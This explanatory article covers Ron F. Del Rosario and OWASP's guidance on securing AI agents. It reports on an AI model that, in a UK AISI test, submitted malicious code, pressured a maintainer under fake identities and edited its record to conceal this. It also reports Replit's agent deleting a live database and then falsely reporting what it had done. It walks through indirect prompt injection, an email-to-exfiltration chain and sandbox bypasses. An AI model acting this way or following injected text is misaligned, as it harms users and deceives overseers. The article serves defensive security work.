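# Ron F. Del Rosario and the OWASP guidance on securing AI agents

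## Who is Ron F. Del Rosario, and what is the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative?

Ron F. Del Rosario is a software security specialist who heads AI security for part of SAP, the German business-software company. He also co-leads the Agentic Security Initiative, a volunteer group that writes free guidance on securing AI agents, which use a language model to choose steps towards a goal and carry them out through other software. The group belongs to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security. Since late 2024 the Initiative has published a catalogue of threats, design guides and a ranked list of risks. Most of these texts have many contributors, and Del Rosario has published less under his own name.

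### Career

The only account of Del Rosario's career that gives dates is *Ron F. Del Rosario*, a page on the recruiting site Stackforce whose text seems to come from a profile he wrote himself. It is a weak source, and its "CEO" label matches none of the jobs it lists. But the employers it lists match those on *Ron del Rosario*, an organisation-chart page on The Org.

Del Rosario worked as a voice-network engineer in the Philippines for Five9, a maker of call-centre software, in 2006 and 2007. He later became the company's first security engineer and was its information security officer until October 2017, when he moved to SAP. There he spent three months from December 2018 on an internal fellowship, researching how machine learning could stop confidential data from leaking. From July 2021 to March 2023 he was at the security company Palo Alto Networks, where he led the US team of product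 security architects. He also co-led its threat modelling service. (A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, what can go wrong and what its builders do about it.)

He returned to SAP in April 2023 as chief security architect for Intelligent Spend and Business Network, the division for procurement and supplier software, and became its head of AI security two years later. His biography on OWASP's *Core Team Member* page confirms the later title and states that he has worked in AI security since 2018. Stackforce is the only source for his move to the equivalent post for SAP's supply chain software in January 2026, and OWASP still lists the earlier post.

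Stackforce also credits him with talks at RSA, DEF CON and Black Hat, three large security conferences, and with numerous podcasts, but gives no titles or recordings. The evidence of his views is therefore his signed writing.

### Agents, tools, prompt injection and least privilege

An email assistant illustrates the ideas the guidance depends on. Suppose a user asks it every morning to summarize new messages. The assistant is an agent if its language model chooses each step, such as opening the inbox, skipping the newsletters, looking up an earlier message in the same thread, or writing the summary. After each step, the program feeds the result back to the model so it can choose the next one. A tool is any function or outside service the model can call, such as the one that fetches the messages.

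Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can type it directly into a chat window. Agents also face indirect prompt injection, which is harder to deal with because the text is inside material the model reads. For example, an attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. When the user asks for the usual summary, the model reads the email, and if the attack works, the agent searches for the information and forwards it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the Initiative's other long-standing co-lead, describes a real exploit of this kind called EchoLeak, in which Microsoft's Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions without the victim having to click anything.

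The problem is hard to remove because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data separate. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that language models have no such separation, so every defence "lowers probability without reaching zero".

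The much older rule of least privilege gives a user or program only the access its current task needs. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not send them. Without a tool or permission to send mail, the agent cannot forward the inbox, though the malicious email can still spoil the summary.

### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP's work on the subject began with a list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recalls in O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he began collecting research on the security of large language models (LLMs) in spring 2023. He summarised the papers with ChatGPT, asked it to draft a top ten in the style of OWASP's list for web applications, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders. The project opened in May 2023. By early 2024, on OWASP's count, it had more than 600 contributing experts, all volunteers.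 In March 2025 OWASP (2025) renamed the project the GenAI Security Project and made the list one initiative within it. The project now claims over 30,000 members, but this is a count of its LinkedIn members and a poor guide to how many people write or review its work.

Until 2026 the ranking was based on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners about which risks mattered most. The 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) released in November 2024, ranked "excessive agency" sixth, and this is the entry closest to the Initiative's later work. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever triggered that output. The trigger could be a prompt injection, a compromised fellow agent or simply an error by a poor model. OWASP traces the weakness to three causes, and its worked example is an email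 assistant like the one above.

| Cause | OWASP's illustration | Remedy for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them | Use a tool that can only read mail |
| Excessive permissions | A tool meant to read a database logs in with an account that can also alter it | Log in to the mail service with read-only access |
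| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | Make the user review each draft and press "send" |

OWASP adds that the system receiving a request should decide whether the action is allowed, rather than the model. For instance, a database should refuse a deletion request from an account with read-only access. OWASP lists logging and rate limits further down, as ways to reduce the damage once something has gone wrong.

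Excessive agency rose to third in the 2026 edition, published at the start of August. This was the first edition to use records of actual incidents. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to assign a risk. These incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for three quarters. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data would not override collective judgement. The incident data can still move an entry when it differs greatly from the vote, but it can't reorder the whole list.

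Prompt injection shows how much the weighting matters. It stayed first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if practitioners overrated the danger.

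The case for excessive agency looks firmer. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, said in the OWASP (2026) release that it is the risk where expert opinion most clearly matches the record, though he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Jeremy London of Keeper Security explains the rise more simply, saying that most applications were chat windows or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with memory, file access and many-step tasks were the norm by 2026. Unbounded consumption, the risk that an application runs up uncontrolled use and cost, climbed further, from tenth to sixth.

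Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that limiting this agency leaves the system less secure. He would rather have fast feedback when something fails than another check before the agent acts. His objection has some force against requiring human approval for every action, which is slow and can stop a repair. It is much weaker against the other two remedies in the table, because a system can repair itself without write access to unrelated databases.

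More broadly, the 2026 edition advises assuming that someone will eventually fool the model, and limiting what a fooled model can reach. This is a change from three years earlier, when, Wilson says, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, something that enough care could largely avoid. In a column that Constantin (2026) summarises in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, and a checkpoint between the model and anything it acts on. A person should also approve whatever is hard to reverse.

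Del Rosario is not known to have worked on either edition. Constantin names Wilson and Rock Lambros as the leads of the 2026 edition, and OWASP's release on it does not mention Del Rosario. Stackforce lists his OWASP role under the Top 10's name, which is easy to misread as authorship, but the role it describes is leading the Agentic Security Initiative. The lists are best treated as background to his work.

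### The Agentic Security Initiative

OWASP (2024) announced the Initiative on 15 December 2024 as an extension of the work on excessive agency. It argued that agents that plan and revise their own strategy might work around safeguards, and that long-term memory gives attackers a new place to plant false information. Tools that run code or call outside services create further security gaps. Groups of agents also make human-in-the-loop oversight harder, because a person must approve certain actions before they happen but cannot follow so many exchanges. OWASP promised a threat model and a guide for builders by February 2025.

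The announcement named no leaders. Stackforce lists Del Rosario as founding co-lead from November 2024. The other co-lead is Sotiropoulos, who runs the security firm Deep Cyber and sits on the GenAI Security Project's board. OWASP's *Helen Oakley* page credits Oakley, another SAP vice president, with co-leading the agentic work, and CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin* page lists Kokuykin, who heads the AI security company HiveTrace, as a co-lead. Either more people have become co-leads since the start, or OWASP uses the title loosely. Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 include all four in the core team of nine.

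An Expert Review Board of eleven provides what Sotiropoulos calls additional oversight. Its members include Bargury; Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency; two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in London; and two members of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The reviewers are experts, but some work for companies that sell products in the same field.

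The main publications and events so far are these:

- **December 2024:** launch of the Initiative.
- **Early 2025:** *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which OWASP's *Agentic Security* page describes as the first in a series of guides.
- **Later in 2025:** a guide to threat modelling for systems of several agents, and a guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications*.
- **December 2025:** the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list from the one for LLM applications. OWASP (2025) names Keren Katz and Sotiropoulos as its co-leads.
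- **June 2026:** launch of the Agentic Research Council.

The threat guide lists Del Rosario as co-lead among about forty contributors but does not identify which passages he wrote. He and six others signed an article on the agentic Top 10 in the winter issue of AI Cyber (2026), a trade magazine. His most personal contribution is a paper, written with co-authors, on Plan-then-Execute, a design in which an agent fixes its whole plan before it reads any outside data.

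The Initiative is trying to reach beyond practitioners through its Agentic Research Council. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported the council's launch ahead of a formal presentation on 4 June. The council plans to keep a public list of research topics, hold regular working groups and sponsor doctoral work, with the results informing guidance and standards. Sotiropoulos told Poireault that such exchange between researchers and practitioners already happened "in an ad hoc fashion" and needed coordinating. He argued that agents shorten the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use, so defenders need controls that monitor agents as they run, and that conventional standards take too long to supply them. The council's first topic is the security of agents that interact with one another. Its members had not yet agreed on how they would work when Sotiropoulos spoke.

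## What can go wrong with an AI agent, and what does the guidance advise?

Del Rosario co-led OWASP's threat guide *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), which the Initiative's later work builds on. OWASP revised it as version 1.1 in December 2025. The guide covers only threats that agents create or make worse, and leaves ordinary software flaws to other OWASP guides.

### Six questions about an agent

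OWASP describes an agent as a language model with tools and storage. The storage includes a record of the current session, often a long-term memory that lasts between sessions, and collections of documents the agent can search. An attacker can redirect the agent's plan, plant false entries in its memory or use its tools against their owner.

OWASP wrote six yes-or-no questions for threat modelling instead of following any of the existing formal methods, partly because those methods can put off newcomers. Each "yes" points to a group of threats and a matching playbook, a checklist of measures for prevention, response and monitoring.

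| Question about the agent | Threats if the answer is yes | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | Goal manipulation; misaligned and deceptive behaviour; actions that nobody can trace afterwards | 1. Reasoning |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations, where one false statement feeds later decisions | 2. Memory |
| Does it act through tools or outside systems? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of the protocols that link agents and tools; supply chain compromise | 3. Tools |
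| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing | 4. Identity and privileges |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulation of users | 5. Human oversight |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned messages; rogue agents; human attacks that exploit trust between agents | 6. Communication |

The questions are quick to use, though the 17 threats overlap a good deal. The guide also shows signs of hasty revision. One passage still explains why supply chain attacks don't need their own entry, although version 1.1 has one.

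### Goals, memory and tools

In goal manipulation, an attacker replaces the user's aim with their own. It often starts with prompt injection, but OWASP treats it as a wider threat because an agent carries its plan from one step to the next. An attacker can add small sub-goals over time, so the agent drifts from the user's aim while each step still looks reasonable. OWASP recommends having a second model monitor the agent and flag large departures from its goal. OWASP does not discuss what happens if the attacker's text manipulates the second model too.

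The effects of memory poisoning can outlast the conversation in which it happens. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free. The agent then accepts bookings without payment. When agents share memory, a false refund policy planted once can mislead every agent that looks it up. Playbook 2 advises builders to scan new entries before saving them, record where each came from, keep users' sessions apart and store snapshots for recovery. It also calls for "probabilistic truth-checking" against trusted sources, but doesn't explain how to do it.

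Tool misuse occurs when an agent does something harmful while staying within its permissions. For example, an attacker tampers with a booking agent's request so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. An agent can also cause harm by combining tool calls that each look legitimate. Playbook 3 recommends checks on individual calls, limits on how often an agent can make them, and sandboxes (isolated environments) that the system wipes after each use.

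### Privileges, identity and the confused deputy

In privilege compromise, the agent gets access it should not have. An attacker might persuade it to take on administrator rights for troubleshooting, then exploit a configuration error to keep them. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker uses an agent's access to several company systems to get from personnel records into finance.

A related weakness is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than the person making a request uses that authority on the person's behalf. Suppose an employee cannot open the payroll database, but the company's AI assistant can. If the assistant doesn't check who is asking, the employee can get salary data by asking for it. OWASP advises limiting the agent's access when it acts for a user and checking that the user has the right to make the request.

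This remedy works against an employee who asks for data they aren't entitled to. It is less effective against indirect prompt injection, because the hidden instructions run in the session of a user who is entitled to the data, as happened in EchoLeak.

Agents also have their own accounts and keys, known as non-human identities. A program's key may work for months with little supervision, whereas a person logs in for a session that others can monitor. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived key in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to impersonate the agent across several company services. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model or get past any safeguards in the chat interface. The access lasts until someone cancels or replaces the key.

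Playbook 4 recommends credentials that expire quickly, cryptographic proof of identity and repeated authentication during long sessions. OWASP's 2026 governance report also covers credentials. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, organisations need to know which credential each agent holds, what the agent can use and who can shut it down. This is probably the easiest advice in the guide for an existing security team to adopt, because the team already manages accounts for staff and software.

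### The office assistant, step by step

OWASP applies its list to an assistant that can read a user's email, files and calendar. It describes the attacks one threat at a time, but several of them fit together into a single theft:

1. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. The user asks for a summary of new mail, and the assistant reads the instructions and adopts them as its task. This is goal manipulation. Playbook 1 advises checking that the agent's behaviour still matches its original goal.
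2. The assistant searches the user's messages and files for sensitive information. This is tool misuse, because it has permission to read them. Playbook 3 recommends just-in-time access, which gives the agent a tool only when the task requires it and withdraws it straight afterwards. A summary of new mail needs no file search. If a configuration error also exposes files that the user cannot open, the threat is privilege compromise, and the role-based permissions in Playbook 4 apply.
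3. The assistant puts the information in a calendar invitation and sends it to the attacker. This is tool misuse again, and also identity spoofing, since the invitation goes out in the user's name. Playbook 3 recommends detecting chains of commands that get round security policy.
4. The assistant gives the user an ordinary summary. OWASP treats this cover as deceptive behaviour. If nobody logged the assistant's actions, investigators can't reconstruct them either. Tamper-proof logs, from Playbook 1, would reveal the theft but not prevent it.
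5. The hidden text may also tell the assistant to save the instructions in its long-term memory, so that the theft repeats whenever the user returns. This is memory poisoning, and Playbook 2's scan of new entries could catch it.

These controls vary a lot in strength. Steps 1 and 5 rely on software recognising malicious text, which no one can guarantee. Removing the file search in step 2 limits the attacker to the new messages even if the email fools the model. A calendar tool that could not invite outsiders would prevent the leak in step 3. The guide does not state this measure explicitly, but it follows from least privilege.

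Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the general pattern, which the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to this kind of theft if, like the office assistant, it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

### From 17 threats to ten

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter starting point. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December with more than 100 contributors. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sits on the Initiative's review board, reproduces most of the list's definitions. The two lists' definitions match roughly as shown below. The incidents come from a post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announcing the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

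| Top 10 entry | Closest threats in the guide | Incident named in the post |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Goal manipulation | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | Tool misuse; part of resource overload | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege compromise; identity spoofing | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain compromise | An exploit of a GitHub tool connection |
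| 5. Unexpected code execution | Unexpected code execution | A flaw in the agent AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Poisoned messages; protocol abuse | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | Cascading hallucinations | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Manipulation of users | None |
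| 10. Rogue agents | Rogue agents; misaligned behaviour | Replit |

The Top 10 drops the separate entries for untraceable actions and overwhelmed reviewers. Dropping the first matters little, because the list still recommends logging as a remedy for other risks. Dropping the second matters more, because the list recommends human approval or confirmation for several of its risks. It also recommends "least agency", a companion to least privilege that limits how much an agent can do on its own initiative.

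The post is the clearest statement Del Rosario has co-signed on what is new about agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues argue that security changed once AI began taking actions. Hidden text can make an assistant leak data silently, and poisoned memory can alter its behaviour long after the original exchange. Confident explanations can lead people to approve something harmful. They call agents that conceal what they have done and act on their own "far more unsettling". They insist none of this is theoretical, but four of their ten entries have no named incident.

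### Misbehaviour without an attacker

OWASP defines misaligned and deceptive behaviour in two conflicting ways. The guide's summary table describes agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", while the detailed entry attributes the behaviour to attackers who exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to get round constraints. The conflict matters because the two causes need different defences. A filter that looks for injected instructions cannot detect a harmful strategy that an agent develops without them.

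The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since documented a serious case with no attacker. In July 2026 it gave agents a security challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

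In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some prompts also contained an error that made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Because these conditions were unusual, the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do this, but it shows that an agent can attack strangers without a malicious instruction.

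In October, AISI (2026) reported on how alignment failures, in which a model fails to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated its targets as simulated people, on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

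These findings cast doubt on one of OWASP's proposed defences, which is to detect deception by comparing an agent's outputs with its expected reasoning. OWASP acknowledges that such work is at an early stage, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Limits on access look more dependable here because they apply whether the harmful plan came from an attacker or the model.

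### Approval and overwhelmed reviewers

OWASP recommends human approval for risky actions, but it also lists overwhelmed reviewers as a threat. An attacker can flood reviewers with requests, add false deadlines or leave out important details so that they approve requests without reading them.

The guide advises sorting actions by risk, so that the system handles low-risk actions automatically and sends high-risk ones to a person, riskiest first. Playbook 5 also recommends limiting notifications, spreading work between reviewers and giving them short AI-written explanations. The last idea is risky, given that the Top 10 warns about persuasive explanations from agents.

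Reviewers could hardly cope without sorting, but a dangerous sequence can consist of actions that each look safe. In the office example, the assistant reads mail, searches files and creates a calendar invitation, all routine actions. Playbook 3 requires explicit approval for financial, medical and administrative functions, and a calendar invitation does not obviously count as any of these.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Help Net Security also describes, handles this case better because it applies to combinations of capabilities. An agent may have any two parts of Willison's trifecta without supervision, but needs a human in the loop if it has all three. The office assistant would need approval under this rule, however harmless each step seemed. The reviewer would get more requests as a result, unless the builder removed one of the three parts.

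### Real incidents and a drone that never flew

The guide lists real and invented scenarios together, often without distinguishing them. In one real case, an attacker added an instruction to the public code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling it to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the altered version, which reached thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The case is good evidence that an attacker can poison an agent through its supply chain. But the instruction failed to work as intended, so the case does little to support the Top 10 post's claim that agents had used legitimate tools for destructive ends.

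In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could undo the deletion. The threat guide places this under supply chain attacks, although no one had tampered with a component. The Top 10 post places it under rogue agents, which OWASP defines as malicious or compromised, but Replit's agent was apparently neither. The case fits best under misaligned behaviour, using the version of the definition that involves no attacker.

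The weakest example is a simulation in which, OWASP writes, an AI drone "reportedly" treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle, with lethal results. OWASP gives no source, but the story matches one that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. Hamilton soon told the society that he had misspoken, and that the simulation was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The example was still in the guide in December 2025, and OWASP should remove it or label it as hypothetical.

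### The 2026 record

By 2026 the project had many more real cases to draw on. According to Help Net Security, the first edition of OWASP's report on threats, rules and oversight, in 2025, listed plausible threats, while the second, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, links nearly every category of risk to published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or breach reports. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten entries in the agentic Top 10.

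Several of the cases are supply chain attacks. In March 2026 an autonomous attack bot stole a publishing key for LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. It released two versions with a backdoor, and users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours before the attack ended. In another case, someone published fifteen clean versions of a connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The next version contained a line that stole data. The early versions would have passed a check at installation, which supports Playbook 3's advice to keep monitoring components after adopting them.

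Coding agents account for 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, and they dominate the new data on attacks. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. These counts are a poor way to rank danger because, as VPN Central notes, they seem to rise with a project's popularity and how active its community is. A little-used agent with no advisories may have had fewer people looking for flaws.

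The same record includes failures of the recommended controls. The coding tool Cursor had a list of commands that its agent could run without asking. Attackers could alter the agent's environment so that a harmless command on the list ran their code without the user being asked. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could change the boundaries of its sandbox. Both controls are still worth having, but builders need to keep the settings where neither the agent nor an attacker can change them.

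The threat guide includes no tests of its playbooks, so the AISI incident is some of the more useful evidence on how such controls perform. A human maintainer refused the malicious code despite the fake identities, but had only one suspicious submission to review rather than hundreds. Security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI found that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident did not test its strength. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

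## How can an agent be built to withstand prompt injection?

Limits on access still apply when a prompt injection succeeds, and a builder can build some of them into the agent's design. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (September 2025), by Del Rosario, Klaudia Krawiecka and Christian Schroeder de Witt, recommends doing this with the Plan-then-Execute design, which settles the plan before any outside data arrives. The paper is the most detailed account of Del Rosario's views under his own name. Schroeder de Witt is an engineering researcher at the University of Oxford, and Krawiecka's listed affiliation is the ACM, a society for computing professionals.

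Early attempts to secure language models relied heavily on instructions, such as telling the model never to obey malicious text. Del Rosario and colleagues call this "brittle and fundamentally unreliable". They prefer to assume that an attacker will sometimes take over the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do.

### ReAct and Plan-then-Execute

The paper contrasts Plan-then-Execute with ReAct (short for "reason and act"), one of the most common agent designs. A ReAct agent works in a loop in which the model writes a thought about what to do next, calls a tool, and uses the result to form the next thought. This makes the agent adaptable, because it can try something else as soon as a search fails. But it also lets every tool result influence what the agent does next. If a web page contains an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside site,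 the model may adopt that as its next action.

Plan-then-Execute divides the work between two components, with two optional ones for riskier tasks:

- The planner is usually a powerful model. It turns the user's request into a list of steps in a fixed format, for example a task description and the name of a tool for each step.
- The executor carries out the steps one at a time. It can be ordinary code, a small model or even a complete ReAct agent that handles a single step.
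- The verifier checks the plan before the executor starts. It can be a person, a program that applies rules, or another model with different instructions from the planner's.
- The refiner corrects any problems the verifier finds, although the planner can also do this.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this design as the default for any task that needs more than one or two tool calls. They accept that ReAct suits simple questions better, because a planning agent has to finish its whole plan before it acts, which keeps the user waiting.

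### Why injected text cannot add a step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. The security argument goes like this:

1. The planner reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes two steps: search for the report, then summarise and email it.
2. The software stores the plan. The attacker has had no chance to influence it, because no outside text has reached the planner.
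3. The executor fetches the report, which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger.
4. The software moves on to the second step, whatever the report contains. The plan has no step for forwarding the inbox, so the agent doesn't forward it.

Del Rosario and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. An attacker may corrupt the data a program handles but cannot change which operations it performs or their order.

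The argument holds only if the user's request contains no injection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that the design does not protect against an injection there, which can happen when a user unknowingly pastes in text from an attacker's website. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere, describe six designs that resist injection, including Plan-then-Execute. Del Rosario and colleagues list a post by Simon Willison about the paper among their references.

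A more serious limit is that the plan controls which actions the agent takes but not the text that passes between them. In Del Rosario and colleagues' company report example, an attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message in the report. The agent then summarises the report and emails the malicious content to the chief executive, exactly as planned.

### How much of each step the plan fixes

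The protection also depends on how detailed the plan is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a request to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Their plan has two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email. The planner has already filled in John Doe's address and left only the body of the email blank, so a malicious calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

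Del Rosario and colleagues provide looser sample code for LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. Each step contains only a task description and a tool name. A second model chooses the details when it carries out the step, and its prompt includes the results of all earlier steps. In the sample task, the agent looks up the weather in San Francisco, multiplies 100 by 5 and writes both answers to a file called results.txt. But the writing tool accepts any file name, so a malicious weather page could try to persuade the model to overwrite a different file, and the agent would still be following its plan.

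The executor in this sample is also a small ReAct agent, which can call its one tool more than once. If that tool sent email, injected text might make the executor send a second message to the attacker. The paper's claim that an injection cannot cause an unplanned action is therefore too strong for its own code. The plan stops the attacker from bringing in a new tool, but it doesn't fully control how the executor uses the tools it has. Builders can close much of this gap by having the planner set recipients and file names in advance and ordinary code reject any other value or extra call.

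### One tool at a time

Del Rosario and colleagues present Plan-then-Execute as a foundation that needs several other controls. The first is least privilege at each step. If an agent has to calculate a total and then email it, the executor should have only the calculator during the calculation, so an injection at that point can't send an email. The planner may need no tools at all.

They also suggest giving each agent a role with permanent limits. An agent with the role "DataReader" could never write data or contact outsiders. Step-by-step access depends on the plan being right, but a role can still block an email tool that the planner wrongly assigns to a step.

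Neither control prevents the attack on the chief executive, because the agent needs the email tool for that step and sending email is part of its role.

### A separate model for untrusted text

Another control, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, uses two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so an injection can manipulate it but can't make it act.

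The weak point is whatever passes from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could summarise a web page or extract facts from it in a strict format. They treat the result as sanitised, but a summary is free text and could repeat the attacker's instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are stricter and offer two ways to prevent this:

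- The software can restrict the answer to a harmless form. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself wrongly included, but can't tell the agent to send anything else.
- The software can also hide the answer from the privileged model. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, the privileged model sees only a placeholder. It can ask for a message to go to that placeholder, and ordinary software fills in the real address when it calls the tool.

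The placeholder keeps instructions away from the privileged model but doesn't ensure that the data is true. If an attacker wrote the document, the address may be the attacker's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a design that combines this separation with a more exact plan. The model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to a model that has no tools. The researchers acknowledge that a malicious calendar entry could still change the content of the email to John Doe. The same is true of the company report, so catching the phishing message requires a check on the content itself.

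### Filters and human approval

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend checking tool results before the agent uses them and filtering anything it sends out. A filter might look for script tags, known injection phrases or personal data. Some checks are exact, such as requiring a result to be a number, but recognising a persuasive phishing message is much harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that detectors force an attacker to fool two systems instead of one, but aren't guaranteed to stop every attack.

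The advice on human approval is less consistent. Del Rosario and colleagues cite a user study by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, which found that involving users in planning did not reliably produce better plans. The model's mistakes could look convincing, and users sometimes added new ones. Users were better at catching errors when reviewing a specific action, such as sending an email. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend automatic planning, with a person approving each risky step before it runs. For the most critical systems, however, they recommend that an expert approve the whole plan before anything runs, even though they warn that convincing plans can mislead experts.

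Approving the plan is particularly weak against indirect injection because the reviewer sees the plan before the agent has read the malicious text, when nothing looks suspicious. In the company report example, a plan to summarise a report and email it looks reasonable. A reviewer might notice the phishing message only by reading the finished email, so approval just before it is sent is probably more useful against this threat.

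### Sandboxes and the three frameworks

Del Rosario and colleagues treat a sandbox as essential for agents that write and run their own code. The software creates a temporary container, copies the code in, runs it, collects the output and destroys the container. They allow lighter isolation for low-risk work such as formatting a summary.

The paper explains how to build this in three frameworks, which differ in how much of it they provide. The table describes the frameworks as the paper presented them in 2025.

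| Framework | How it separates planning from execution | Limits on tools for each step | Sandbox for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The developer draws a graph with separate points for planning and execution | The developer has to program them | The developer has to add one |
| CrewAI | A manager agent plans and delegates tasks to worker agents | Built in: a task's tool list overrides the worker's own list | The developer has to add one |
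| AutoGen | Agents talk in a group chat, and the developer's code decides which one speaks next | The developer has to program them, because tools usually belong to an agent | Built in, using Docker containers |

Developers still need to configure the built-in controls carefully. In CrewAI, a worker gets its full set of tools if the developer doesn't specify a list for the task. With AutoGen, code runs in a Docker container, and Docker normally allows outgoing connections, so a developer who wants to stop data leaking has to turn them off. Del Rosario and colleagues write instead that code in the container cannot reach the network unless someone configures it to.

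The LangGraph sample also breaks the paper's rule, because its calculator runs any expression the model writes as Python code on the host machine. The sample first removes Python's built-in functions, but attackers can get around that with known techniques. Anyone who copies the code should replace the calculator with one that accepts only arithmetic.

### The problem with re-planning

A fixed plan doesn't help when a website is down or an early result makes the later steps pointless. Some tasks are also hard to plan without reading the data first. A programming agent usually has to read the code before it can tell what to change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match Plan-then-Execute to three of their ten example applications: a file assistant, a database agent, and an email and calendar assistant. For the software engineering agent, they list only the separation of trusted and untrusted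 text.

Del Rosario and colleagues handle failed plans by adding a re-planner. After each step, a model receives the user's original objective, the original plan and the results of every step so far. The model then decides whether to continue, write a new plan or stop. They recommend this for all production systems and say it turns a brittle script into a system that can correct itself.

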